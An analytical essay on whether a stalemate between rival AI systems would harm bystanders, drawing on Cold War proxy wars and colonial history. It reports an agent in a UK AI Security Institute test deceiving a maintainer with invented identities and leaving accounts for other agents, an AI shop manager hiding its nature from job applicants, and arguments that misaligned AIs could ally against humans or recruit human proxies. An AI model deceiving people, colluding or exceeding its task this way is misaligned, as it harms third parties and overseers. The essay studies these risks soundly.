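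About 36,600 Americans died in the Korean War and 58,200 in Vietnam, roughly 3% of the battle deaths in each. Some 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan. The superpowers rarely killed each other's soldiers. The main exception was the air war over Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones and the Soviet Union lost about 300 men. Most of the dead in these three wars and the war in Angola were Koreans, Chinese, Vietnamese, Afghans and Angolans.

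Battle deaths understate the harm done by these wars, and Lacina and Gleditsch themselves urged more attention to displacement and disease. Angola's war may have killed about 1.5 million people, more than nine times the number who died in battle. Even the number of violent deaths is uncertain. Plus Magazine's *Global war death toll should be tripled* describes estimates based on World Health Organization surveys that asked people about relatives who had died. Across a dozen countries, these estimates averaged three times those in the standard databases. Other conflict researchers have disputed the extrapolation. Our World in Data notes that the main datasets show the same years as especially deadly but often give different death tolls for them.

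In *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018), the historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin takes a much broader view, following three waves of mass violence, beginning in East Asia in 1945. *The Book of the Dead*, a review in The New Rambler, gives his total as twenty million dead in international and civil wars over 45 years, most of them civilians, and says the killing was concentrated in wars closely connected with the Cold War. The publisher's description gives "more than fourteen million dead", which may cover only the regions the book concentrates on.

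Chamberlin adds up deaths in wars connected in some way to the superpowers' rivalry. This count corrects the habit of calling the period a "Long Peace", a phrase that suits Europe better than Asia. The total is not an estimate of how many of the dead would have lived without the rivalry, let alone without nuclear weapons.

The dates create a further problem. The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands*, another review, puts the dead of the Chinese civil war after 1946 at 2 million to 2.5 million. That war was nearly over when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Korean War began ten months after the test, when the Soviet Union still had little ability to hit the United States with nuclear weapons. A mutual stalemate cannot have caused either war, because it did not yet exist. Lacina and Gleditsch also found that global battle deaths fell over most of the period from 1946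 to 2002, even though the nuclear balance was more secure in the later decades than in the first. Many other things changed over those years, so the decline does not refute the paradox, but a simple version of the paradox would not predict it.

### Wars the superpowers started, prolonged or supplied

Many of these wars had local causes and might have happened anyway. How much this weakens the case depends on what the superpowers did in each war.

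The Korean War comes closest to a war that a superpower started. The United States and the Soviet Union had divided the peninsula in 1945. Kim Il Sung, the northern leader, wanted to reunite it by force and spent months asking Stalin for permission. Stalin agreed in 1950 and supplied weapons and planners. The conflict had local origins, since Koreans had already killed tens of thousands of one another in uprisings and border fighting, but an invasion on that scale at that time depended on Soviet support.

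In Vietnam, Afghanistan and Angola, the superpowers joined or supplied wars that others had begun. Vietnamese communists had fought France before American troops arrived. Afghans had rebelled against their communist government before the Soviet invasion of 1979. Angola's three nationalist movements were already rivals while fighting Portugal, and after independence in 1975 they fought one another. One side had Soviet arms and Cuban troops, and the other had American and South African help. Outside support let a side that was running out of money or weapons keep fighting, and it brought in aircraft and artillery that local forces could not have made.

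Some of these wars ended soon after superpower support stopped, but others continued. El Salvador's government and rebels made peace in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet Union's collapse, and Mozambique's did the same later that year. The Soviet-backed government in Kabul fell a few months after its aid ended, but the Afghan factions then fought one another. Angola's war went on until 2002 because one side could sell oil and the other diamonds. The support therefore seems to have sustained some wars and only enlarged others. The comparison is rough, since the end of the Cold War also brought new mediators and UN peacekeepers.

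The superpowers were mainly suppliers in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. Iraq started the war for its own reasons, and both superpowers helped Iraq at different times, so it was hardly a contest between them. Our World in Data lists it with Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan among the wars behind the three postwar peaks in battle deaths. Counting every death in it as a result of the superpowers' rivalry would greatly overstate how many deaths that rivalry caused.

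Even where the rivalry clearly made a war worse, the nuclear stalemate may not have been the reason. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union armed opposite sides in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, before nuclear weapons existed. Without nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow might still have backed the clients they did in Angola and Afghanistan. They might also have fought a third world war in Europe that killed more people than all of these wars together. The case that stalemate harmed third parties is strongest where a superpower supported a war abroad because fighting its rival directly was too dangerous, and the local parties could not have sustained the war alone.

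### Third parties in the statistics

Most studies of nuclear pairs are poorly suited to measuring harm to anyone else. In 2010 a torpedo, almost certainly fired by a North Korean submarine, sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* during joint South Korean and US exercises, killing 46 sailors. Bailo and Goldsmith's measure for North Korea and the United States excludes these deaths because the sailors were South Korean. That is correct for a study of that pair, but it means a rivalry can look quiet in the data while it kills people outside the pair.

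Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found, in a large statistical comparison, that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, the notes to a podcast with both researchers, lists forms of indirect conflict, including proxy warfare, aid to another state's security forces, covert action and cyber operations.

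This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that nuclear rivals move their conflicts to other countries, but it is only a correlation. States with nuclear weapons also tend to have money, arms industries and distant clients, which would help them fight through others even without the bomb. The finding concerns how likely indirect conflict is, not how many people die in it.

States without nuclear weapons can also face a nuclear-armed opponent directly. Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in such pairs but no more war. In their view, a state that acquires the bomb widens its interests and starts disputes with states it had not fought before. They found little sign that it relies on the bomb for protection while attacking stronger opponents. In 2013, they suggested that a nuclear-armed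 Iran would be more likely to start disputes with new opponents in the Gulf and elsewhere in the Middle East than to step up conflict with its old enemies or Israel.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* challenges that result by showing that it depends on including every pair of states and pooling them in one statistical model. The emboldening effect is much less robust under other approaches. Bailo and Goldsmith made a similar criticism about nuclear pairs. The evidence on direct attacks against non-nuclear states is therefore unsettled too.

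Most of the people killed in the superpowers' contests were third parties, whichever of these studies is right. None of the studies estimates how many of these third parties would have lived if the superpowers had been unable to destroy each other.

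## What did Europe's balance of power mean for the peoples outside it?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as long as the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a story about AI's coming years, thinks colonial history counts against this. In a LessWrong comment from about 2019, he imagined a Native American prophet who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet tells his people that they will benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among European nations, so they should register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo wrote that the prophet "would have been disastrously wrong," and he repeated the comment in *Linkpost*, a 2022 discussion of one of Hanson's essays.

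Kokotajlo was struck that Europeans fought one another constantly and yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He expects that rival AI systems would likewise find a way to leave people out of whatever deal they reached, even if they competed furiously or fought. Other writers on AI risk compare a single superintelligence to the European states that carved up Africa. That comparison leaves out the rivalry between those states, which is the part relevant to a stalemate between AI systems.

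Kokotajlo's comment is short, and he did not present it as a work of history. The prophet would have been more wrong in some places and times than in others.

### The Concert of Europe

No state in eighteenth-century Europe could dominate the rest, but this balance of power did not keep the peace, and European wars spread overseas. During the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, armies fought in Germany, North America, India and the Caribbean.

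After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia tried to keep the peace by consulting one another, and in 1818 they admitted France. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. It had few written rules, but the great powers expected one another to consult before moving a border, take crises to a conference and avoid humiliating a rival. They fought no war among themselves until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the Crimean War.

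A small country inside Europe's balance of power could benefit from it. When the Belgians broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, Europe's five great powers met in London and recognised the new state. In 1839 they guaranteed its neutrality, and the guarantee held for 75 years.

The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the settlement also fenced Europe off from quarrels overseas. Britain kept naval and colonial questions off the agenda at Vienna, where the powers negotiated the peace in 1814–15, and the other governments put up with British supremacy at sea. As a result, a dispute in India or the Caribbean was less likely to start a war in Germany. In the earlier illustration, this corresponds to a lower q, the chance that a contest in the periphery would escalate to ruin.

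The European powers' habits of restraint toward one another did not extend to peoples outside Europe. France invaded Algeria in 1830, and hundreds of thousands of Algerians died of violence, hunger and disease over the next few decades. Britain went to war with China in 1839, largely to keep a market open for opium, and in 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing together. European governments sometimes complained about each other's conquests, but none called a conference to protect Algeria or China.

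The Ottoman Empire comes closest to a direct test of the prophet's advice. In 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, the powers formally admitted it to the Concert and promised to respect its independence and territory. By 1882 France had taken over Tunisia, Britain Cyprus and Egypt, and Austria-Hungary Bosnia, all Ottoman at least in name. The empire itself survived until after the First World War, partly because the powers could not agree on who should have Constantinople.

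Unlike rivals in a nuclear stalemate, members of the Concert could defeat one another without being ruined themselves, as Prussia did to Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Fear of revolution and exhaustion after two decades of war explain much of their restraint before 1854. The Concert is therefore evidence about rivals who preferred not to fight each other, and only indirectly about rivals who would be ruined by fighting.

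### Bismarck and the Berlin Conference

In 1871 Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, expected the French to want them back, so he encouraged France to seek compensation overseas. In 1879 he told the French ambassador that the Tunisian pear was ripe and that it was time for France to pick it. French troops occupied Tunisia in 1881, and the Tunisians lost their independence. Italy, which had wanted Tunisia for itself, allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary the following year.

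Here a government deliberately diverted a rivalry towards a weaker target, which is more than Snyder's argument predicts. But Bismarck probably only removed an obstacle to expansion that France already wanted. France had held neighbouring Algeria for fifty years, French investors had money in Tunisia, and Britain had already hinted that it would not object. The diversion was also incomplete. Many French politicians thought that soldiers sent to Asia belonged on the German border, and Jules Ferry, the prime minister most committed to colonies, lost office in 1885 after a setback in Vietnam.

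Bismarck hosted the Berlin Conference, which ran from November 1884 to February 1885 and drew fourteen governments. They declared free trade in the Congo basin, opened the Congo and Niger rivers to shipping, and set rules for new claims on the African coast. A power had to notify the others of its claim and keep some real authority in the place, although Britain secured an exemption from the second duty for protectorates. The rules did not cover the interior, where most of the land lay, and contrary to popular accounts, the diplomats did not divide Africa there with a map and a ruler.

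Pairs of governments drew most of the borders in separate treaties, before and after the conference. In 1890, for example, Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar and gave up some claims on the East African mainland. In return, Britain handed over Heligoland, an island off Germany's North Sea coast.

The Berlin Conference did settle who could take part in the bargaining. No African government attended, though the Sultan of Zanzibar had asked for an invitation. The signatories promised to watch over the preservation and welfare of African peoples, but made nobody responsible for enforcing the promise. Over the same months they recognised the claim to a private state in the Congo of Leopold II, king of Belgium, a small country that owed its own safety to the powers' guarantee. Leopold's agents in the Congo took hostages and killed or mutilated people to make villages collect rubber.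 Millions may have died, but estimates differ enormously because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

### Did peace in Europe cause the expansion?

Bismarck's policy is the best evidence that it did. Peace in Europe also freed troops and ships that the powers would otherwise have needed against each other, and the separation Schroeder describes between European politics and colonial disputes made it safer to use them abroad.

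The timing of European conquest overseas fits poorly with the periods of peace among the great powers. The Concert of Europe was strongest between 1815 and 1854, but the Scramble for Africa, in which European states seized nearly the whole continent, began around 1880, after the great powers had fought several wars against one another. European states had also made large conquests while at war with each other. Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires in decades when it was repeatedly fighting France, and Britain's East India Company won control of Bengal during the Seven Years' War.

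The historian D. K. Fieldhouse estimated that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914, counting former colonies that their descendants governed. Their share grew by about 0.4 percentage points a year before 1878 and 0.5 afterwards, so the pace hardly changed when the Scramble for Africa began. Much of the earlier growth came from settlers in the United States, whose advance had little to do with European diplomacy. Other causes of expansion would have operated whether or not Europe was at peace. Quinine, river steamers and machine guns made conquest easier, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 after a nationalist revolt alarmed its investors and seemed to threaten the Suez Canal.

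Peace in Europe seems to have changed how European powers expanded more than how much. When they were at war with each other, they needed local allies and paid for their support, but in peacetime they could trade claims among themselves and had less reason to ask what the inhabitants wanted.

### Peoples between two empires

In *Indigenous Continent*, Hämäläinen (2022) argues that colonial expansion in North America was not inevitable and that the continent remained overwhelmingly Indigenous well into the nineteenth century. If Kokotajlo's prophet had lived among the Haudenosaunee in 1720, his people could have relied on a balance of power for another forty years.

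The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. In 1701 they made peace with New France and its Native allies, and that same summer they renewed their ties with the English. They lived beside the routes between the Atlantic colonies and the Great Lakes, and their warriors were better at forest fighting than most European troops. Each empire gave them gunpowder, cloth and tools, partly to keep them from joining the other. If either empire had attacked them, it would have driven them to the other side.

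The confederacy's divisions shifted with circumstances, according to Far Outliers (2023), a history blog, although settlers believed it had split into a pro-French and a pro-English faction. Further south, the Choctaws, some 20,000 people, organised themselves into Eastern, Western and Sixtown villages to deal flexibly with different colonies. Leaders there and among the neighbouring nations had small followings, so Europeans had no single person to win over.

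This position required two empires. France lost Canada in 1760 and gave up its remaining mainland claims by 1763. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, had already cut back the gifts and restricted the sale of gunpowder, since the Native nations no longer had another supplier. In 1763 peoples around the Great Lakes and the Ohio River, along with many of the Seneca, a Haudenosaunee nation, captured most of the smaller British forts west of the Appalachians. Britain resumed the gifts and forbade colonists to settle beyond the mountains. The ability to hurt the remaining empire therefore still gave Native nations some leverage, but not for long. A treaty in 1768 opened a large area south of the Ohio to settlers.

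When the American colonies rebelled, the Haudenosaunee confederacy divided. Most of the Oneida and Tuscarora sided with the Americans, and most of the others with Britain. Humanities New York's *Land, Liberty, and Loss in Northern Haudenosaunee Territories During the American Revolution* stresses that Haudenosaunee warriors fought for their own liberty, not that of the patriots or loyalists. One Mohawk leader, Atiatonharónkwen Louis Cook, had allied with the French before he allied with the Americans. In 1779 American troops burned about forty Haudenosaunee towns. Four years later Britain signed a peace treaty that gave its Native allies' lands to the United States and did not mention those allies. This episode matches Kokotajlo's warning more closely than any other in this history.

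Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In 1855 King Mongkut gave up part of his sovereignty in a treaty with Britain that capped import duties at 3% and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. His son Chulalongkorn reorganised the army and the administration on European lines. French gunboats still forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, after which Siam, on British advice, gave up its lands east of the Mekong, which make up most of present-day Laos.

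In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the central river plain around Bangkok. They did not consult the Siamese, and the pledge did not cover the outer provinces. By 1909 Siam had ceded more land to both empires. It stayed independent because they preferred a buffer between them to a common border, so they decided how large it would be. After Germany defeated France in 1940, Thailand (formerly Siam) took back some of the land it had lost. Japan, which had no use for a buffer, landed troops in December 1941, and the Thai government yielded within a day.

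Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating Italy in battle. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's services in dealing with other governments, but the Italian text required him to, so Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate. Menelik rejected the claim. He had bought rifles and cannon from Italy itself and from French and Russian suppliers, and some of them arrived through the French port of Djibouti. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian army of fewer than 18,000 and killed some 6,000 of its men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. Menelik also used his rifles to conquer peoples to the south, who had few guns and no European supplier.

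Forty years later, the rivalry that had helped to arm Ethiopia was gone. Mussolini invaded in 1935, when Britain and France wanted his help against Germany. They imposed only partial sanctions, and their foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give him much of the country. They dropped the plan after it leaked, but Italian forces used mustard gas and took Addis Ababa in May 1936. Britain and France still had colonies on Ethiopia's borders, but they had stopped competing with Italy there because Germany threatened them at home.

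Unlike most colonised peoples, all three had a second empire close enough to supply them or object to their conquest. They also had some means of using it. The Haudenosaunee could offer warriors, and Menelik could raise an enormous army. Siam had the weakest forces, but its government could carry out the bargains it made.

Where only one empire was seriously interested in a territory, the inhabitants' ability to resist it still made a difference. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a self-described layperson who had AI partly in mind, compares the Māori of New Zealand with Aboriginal Australians. The Māori acquired firearms through trade, built strong fortifications and had leaders the British could negotiate with. In 1840 many of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which preserved some rights to land, although its English version gave away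 much more sovereignty than the Māori one. The British treated Australia as nobody's land. Both peoples lost most of what they had, but Aboriginal Australians lost more. The essay adds that Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment, so the armed strength of the Māori is only part of the explanation.

The Māori may have benefited from having chiefs who could sign a treaty, and the Choctaws from having no one who could sign for everybody, because their situations differed. A people courted by several powers has reason to stay hard for any of them to capture, while a people facing a single power needs someone who can make an agreement and keep it.

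Most of these peoples could also learn. Menelik's gunners and Chulalongkorn's officials used European methods against European pressure. Kokotajlo thinks the analogy with AI is too kind to humans on this point. A reply in *Linkpost* had objected that humans build AI systems and fit them into human society, which no colonised people did with its colonisers. Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, in the year 1500. Its cliffs keep invaders out, and it admits Europeans only as servants, craftsmen and traders. Its laws forbid Atlanteans to understand European ideas but let them use European guns. By 1800 Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy.

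Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though the Europeans arrived gradually and on Atlantean terms. The law against learning represents his belief that people could not keep up with AI research however hard they tried. The story illustrates this assumption but is not evidence for it. It also treats the Europeans as a single group, which leaves open whether the Atlanteans could have played one nation off against another.

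### Race or cooperation?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further than Kokotajlo. The post claims that colonisers from rival nations coordinated to enslave native peoples despite a long history of bloodshed, and it attributes this to the strong being able to negotiate much faster with each other than with the weak. In its main example, a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe offers to help one of two industrial nations against the other. The two nations hate each other but talk to each other far more often than to him, and they eventually make a deal at his expense.

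A commenter objected that history had gone differently. The industrial nations "absolutely fought against each other", various peoples picked a side, and colonisation was a race with "very little inter-colonizer cooperation". The post's author asked how often the colonised had ended up better off. The commenter replied that outcomes varied greatly and that the choice of ally seemed to matter. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The commenter did not claim that the colonised had generally ended up better off.

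The examples support the point about allies only in part. The Mohegan and Narragansett fought alongside the English, who won the Pequot War of 1636–38, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Mystic Massacre of 1637*. The Mohegan stayed allied with the English and kept some of their land, but in 1675 English colonists attacked the Narragansett and killed hundreds of them in a single day. Air & Space/Smithsonian's *Native Intelligence* describes Massasoit, the Wampanoag leader who approached the Plymouth colonists in 1621, as an adroit politician. His alliance with them lasted for his lifetime, but within fifteen years of his death the English had crushed the Wampanoag. Cherokee warriors helped Andrew Jackson win a battle in 1814. As president, Jackson signed the law under which the United States expelled the Cherokee in 1838, and some 4,000 of them died.

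Choosing the right ally could therefore keep a people safe for a generation or more, but the alliance protected them less once the stronger party no longer needed their help. Kokotajlo predicts the same for people who side with one faction of AI systems, because he expects the human members of any coalition to become a liability as the systems grow more powerful.

The commenter is right about cooperation in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when European states fought one another in North America and India. The post's argument is stronger for the period after 1815, since no two European great powers went to war over an overseas colony between then and 1914. They still competed for territory, as in the early 1880s, when agents of France and of Leopold hurried to collect treaties from chiefs on opposite banks of the Congo. But the agents did not shoot at each other, and their governments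 then bargained over who would keep what.

China experienced both cooperation and war between the powers within five years. In 1900 eight powers, including Russia and Japan, sent a joint force against the Boxers, a movement that was killing foreigners and Chinese Christians, and then made China pay a huge indemnity. In 1904 Russia and Japan went to war over Korea and Manchuria and fought much of it on Chinese soil, although China was neutral.

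### Fashoda

In 1898 a colonial dispute over Fashoda, a ruined fort on the upper Nile, nearly led to war between Britain and France. A French captain, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, reached the fort that July with a few officers and about 120 West African soldiers, after a two-year journey from the Atlantic coast. General Kitchener arrived in September with gunboats and a much larger force. He had just come from the Battle of Omdurman, where British and Egyptian troops killed around 10,000 Sudanese in a morning. Each man claimed Fashoda for his side.

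The fort was worthless, but Britain believed that whoever held the upper Nile could threaten Egypt's water. French planners knew this, and had sent Marchand there partly to make Britain negotiate over its occupation of Egypt. They chose a place close to something Britain cared about, as a rival should under the brinkmanship reading. Britain refused to negotiate until Marchand left, and it readied its fleet. France had a weaker navy, a political crisis at home over the Dreyfus affair, no help from its ally Russia, and a more dangerous enemy in Germany. In November, France ordered Marchand to withdraw.

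The outcome fits either reading of the stability–instability paradox, because Britain had both the stronger forces and the greater resolve. But the dispute shows that two powers with strong reasons to avoid a European war could come close to one over a place neither needed. The Shilluk, who lived there, figured in the dispute mainly as the basis for a legal claim. Marchand had a treaty that put them under French protection, but Kitchener reported that their ruler denied making it.

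Britain and France divided the region in 1899. In 1904 they settled their larger quarrel when France accepted Britain's position in Egypt in exchange for British acceptance of French ambitions in Morocco. The deal reconciled the two powers but angered Germany and made its rivalry with France more dangerous. Germany challenged France over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911, and both crises raised fears of a general war in Europe.

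When that war came in 1914, for other reasons, Africans had no protection from it. The Berlin agreement allowed the Congo basin, defined broadly enough to include much of East Africa, to stay neutral in a European war, but Britain and Germany fought across East Africa for four years. Around 100,000 African carriers died in British service, most of them from disease.

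## By what routes could rivalry between AI systems reach humans?

Rival colonial powers took other peoples' land, recruited them as soldiers and porters, and attacked places that no other power would defend. Rival AI systems might similarly compete for resources that people own, use people as proxies, or attack populations that no rival has promised to protect.

### Resources

Even if neither of two AI systems can destroy the other's computers without ruining itself, either could still gain by growing faster. Suppose both start with 100 units of computing power, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 20%. The faster one will be about 50% larger than the other after five years and more than twice as large after ten. At some point it may be able to win a fight at a loss it would accept, which would end the stalemate. Each system therefore has reason to match the other's growth, even if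 it has no immediate use for more computers.

AI systems need chips, electricity, land and minerals to grow, and people own nearly all of these. If these resources are worth competing for, rival systems could buy them instead of seizing them. Two systems that are each trying not to fall behind could keep bidding up the price of a region's electricity even after the local aluminium smelter has closed and some households can no longer pay. This would make the owners of power stations rich and people who only buy electricity poorer, without anyone attacking them or breaking a law.

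Wartime spending had an effect like this in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed two million people or more. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the rice supply was only slightly smaller than usual, but that military spending, much of it around Calcutta, had raised the price beyond what rural labourers could afford. His critics think he underestimated the shortage, but on either account people died partly because a war between great powers had made their food expensive.

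Purchases can also displace people. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep farmers would pay more rent. The law allowed the evictions, and the sheep farmers never had to deal with the tenants.

Lobbying could have similar effects. Governments decide who may build a power line, whose land the builder may buy compulsorily, and how much water a plant may take from a river. If two rivals are racing, a government that refuses their requests may lose the investment to a neighbour that agrees, so even a cautious government has reason to give way.

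All this assumes that a resource people hold limits the systems' growth, and that demand for it rises faster than supply. If the rivals could gain as much from better software as from more power stations, they would have less reason to bid for such resources. The systems must also be able to spend money, directly or through people acting for them.

No AI system is known to have competed for resources on its own account. Companies compete for chips and electricity, but people run those companies. The nearest examples are AI systems managing property on a very small scale. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while the lease cost around $7,500 a month. One founder said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks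 but perhaps lacked the strategic ability to make a profit.

The main reason to doubt that such competition would hurt people is that the rivals would have to pay them. The research organisation Forethought makes a version of this argument for countries without leading AI companies. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and suppliers before it can produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. Competing AI companies may also undercut one another, leaving more of the profit to whoever owns the other inputs. Forethought also describes an AI that helps the United States outgrow every other country without attacking any of them. People elsewhere would then be far poorer than Americans but could still be very rich by today's standards.

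That is plausible if growth adds to what people already have. It is less plausible when the rivals want something whose supply can't grow quickly, such as land beside a river or this year's output of chips, because whoever they outbid goes without. The argument also applies only to people who own something the rivals want to buy, and many people own little except their ability to work.

### People as proxies

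An AI system might recruit people to do things it can't do physically or lacks the legal standing to do, or to hide its own involvement.

At present, the most important route is AI systems' reliance on people for physical work. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying that the shop has human staff because its AI, Luna, knew it needed them, so it advertised the jobs and held interviews by phone. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, joked that nobody has yet found a software interface for a coffee maker.

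The two full-time workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and signed the lease. Luna could not legally employ them or sign the lease itself, because the law treats an AI system as software or property. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can hire people through an online labour platform only if a user gives it payment details or a login. A system acting for itself would therefore need a person or company to own things and sign contracts on its behalf.

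States often use proxies to hide their own involvement. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give the example of Russia, which from 2014 used proxies in eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims without openly going to war. An AI system's proxies might not know that they were proxies. Krook, discussing what could happen rather than actual cases, argues that people who unknowingly carry out part of a crime may lack criminal intent, and that an AI system cannot have such intent in law, so it might be unclear whether anyone was responsible.

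A market for such work already exists on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. It also reports more than 11,000 job ads on the site, but that figure may count places for workers instead of ads. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected every publicly visible job on 20 February 2026 and found 303 posts offering 12,049 places.

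Of those posts, 99 came through channels built for software instead of the ordinary website. The typical fee was $25 per worker, and the typical post drew 29 applications. Simple screening rules flagged 52 posts as likely abuse, such as fraud or impersonation, with one false alarm. The site labelled all 99 software-channel posters as human, so workers could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar could not always tell either, because people can use software channels too. They found only suggestive evidence that any agent was acting on its own initiative.

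According to RetailWire, Luna also did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that knowing would confuse them and put off good candidates. This was a mild deception with a commercial motive. An AI system that wanted human help against a rival would have a much stronger reason to hide that it was an AI.

AI systems might persuade some people to help without being paid. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a human or an AI persuader. The chats usually lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the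 debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI system's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. These limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were linked to about as much persuasion as true ones.

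Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion would change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. A chat with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than taking risks for a stranger, and the effects faded. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the shift in opinion after talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters much more to a sponsor that needs lasting loyalty and cannot keep talking to its recruits than to one that wants a quick errand. The experiments also never had two AI systems trying to persuade the same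 person in opposite directions, as rivals would.

In a case Krook describes, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in royal grounds in 2021. By Krook's account, the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail was mentally ill and had brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the chatbot did not recruit him. But his case illustrates how little we can learn about the most susceptible people from averages over thousands of conversations.

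The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an agent that tried to get harmful code into a public software project to complete a cybersecurity challenge. Although nobody had told it to deceive people, the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the person who maintained the project to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. One model took 17 of those actions.

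AISI had switched off the usual filters for dangerous behaviour and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also can't say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The findings are therefore good evidence that a current system can try to use people in this way, but they aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often one would.

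In all these cases, a single system, or several with the same task, acted on third parties, and none involved rivals competing for people. One of AISI's agents even left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

### The sponsor's problem

Recruiting a proxy is easier than controlling one, because a sponsor and its proxy rarely want exactly the same thing and the sponsor sees only part of what the proxy does. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The CIA had this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to buy back the anti-aircraft missiles it had given to Afghan insurgents and recovered only some of them.

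In a simple model, a proxy has reason to obey if

mL > b

where b is what the proxy gains by cheating, m is the chance that the sponsor notices, and L is what the proxy then loses. Suppose a worker would lose only a $25 fee and has an even chance of being caught. Cheating costs this worker $12.50 on average, so the worker will run an honest errand if it is less than $12.50 worth of trouble. A fee like that will not keep someone loyal who might go to prison.

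An AI sponsor could raise m by checking the work of thousands of people at once, and L by offering steady employment or making threats. Luna's record as a manager is less impressive. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. When Andon Labs asked Luna to review the case, Luna proposed a formal warning, and it recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Another employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

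When about 25 journalists sent requests to another of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson found the agent very good at a single task but overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A network of proxies would involve hundreds of tasks at once. But these were particular systems in the first half of 2026, a poor guide to rivals powerful enough to ruin one another.

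Proxies also have reason to distrust their sponsor. Of the 37 jobs on RentAHuman that Mehta and Deshkumar found marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One of the researchers did a small, harmless task as a test and was never paid. If people expect this, they will ask for their money in advance, and then they have less to lose by cheating.

Close control also makes a sponsor easier to identify. The superpowers took part in dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War, and none turned into a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues think one reason is that patrons controlled their proxies only loosely. They worry that AI will weaken this safeguard, since patrons could share intelligence with proxies more closely and autonomous weapons would leave less time to think. They are more confident that AI raises the risk of escalation than that the increase is large.

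People nearby are in danger whether a sponsor controls its proxy loosely or tightly. A loosely controlled proxy may harm them in ways its sponsor never wanted. A tightly controlled proxy is less likely to do that, but a rival may treat its attacks as the sponsor's own and respond with far more force.

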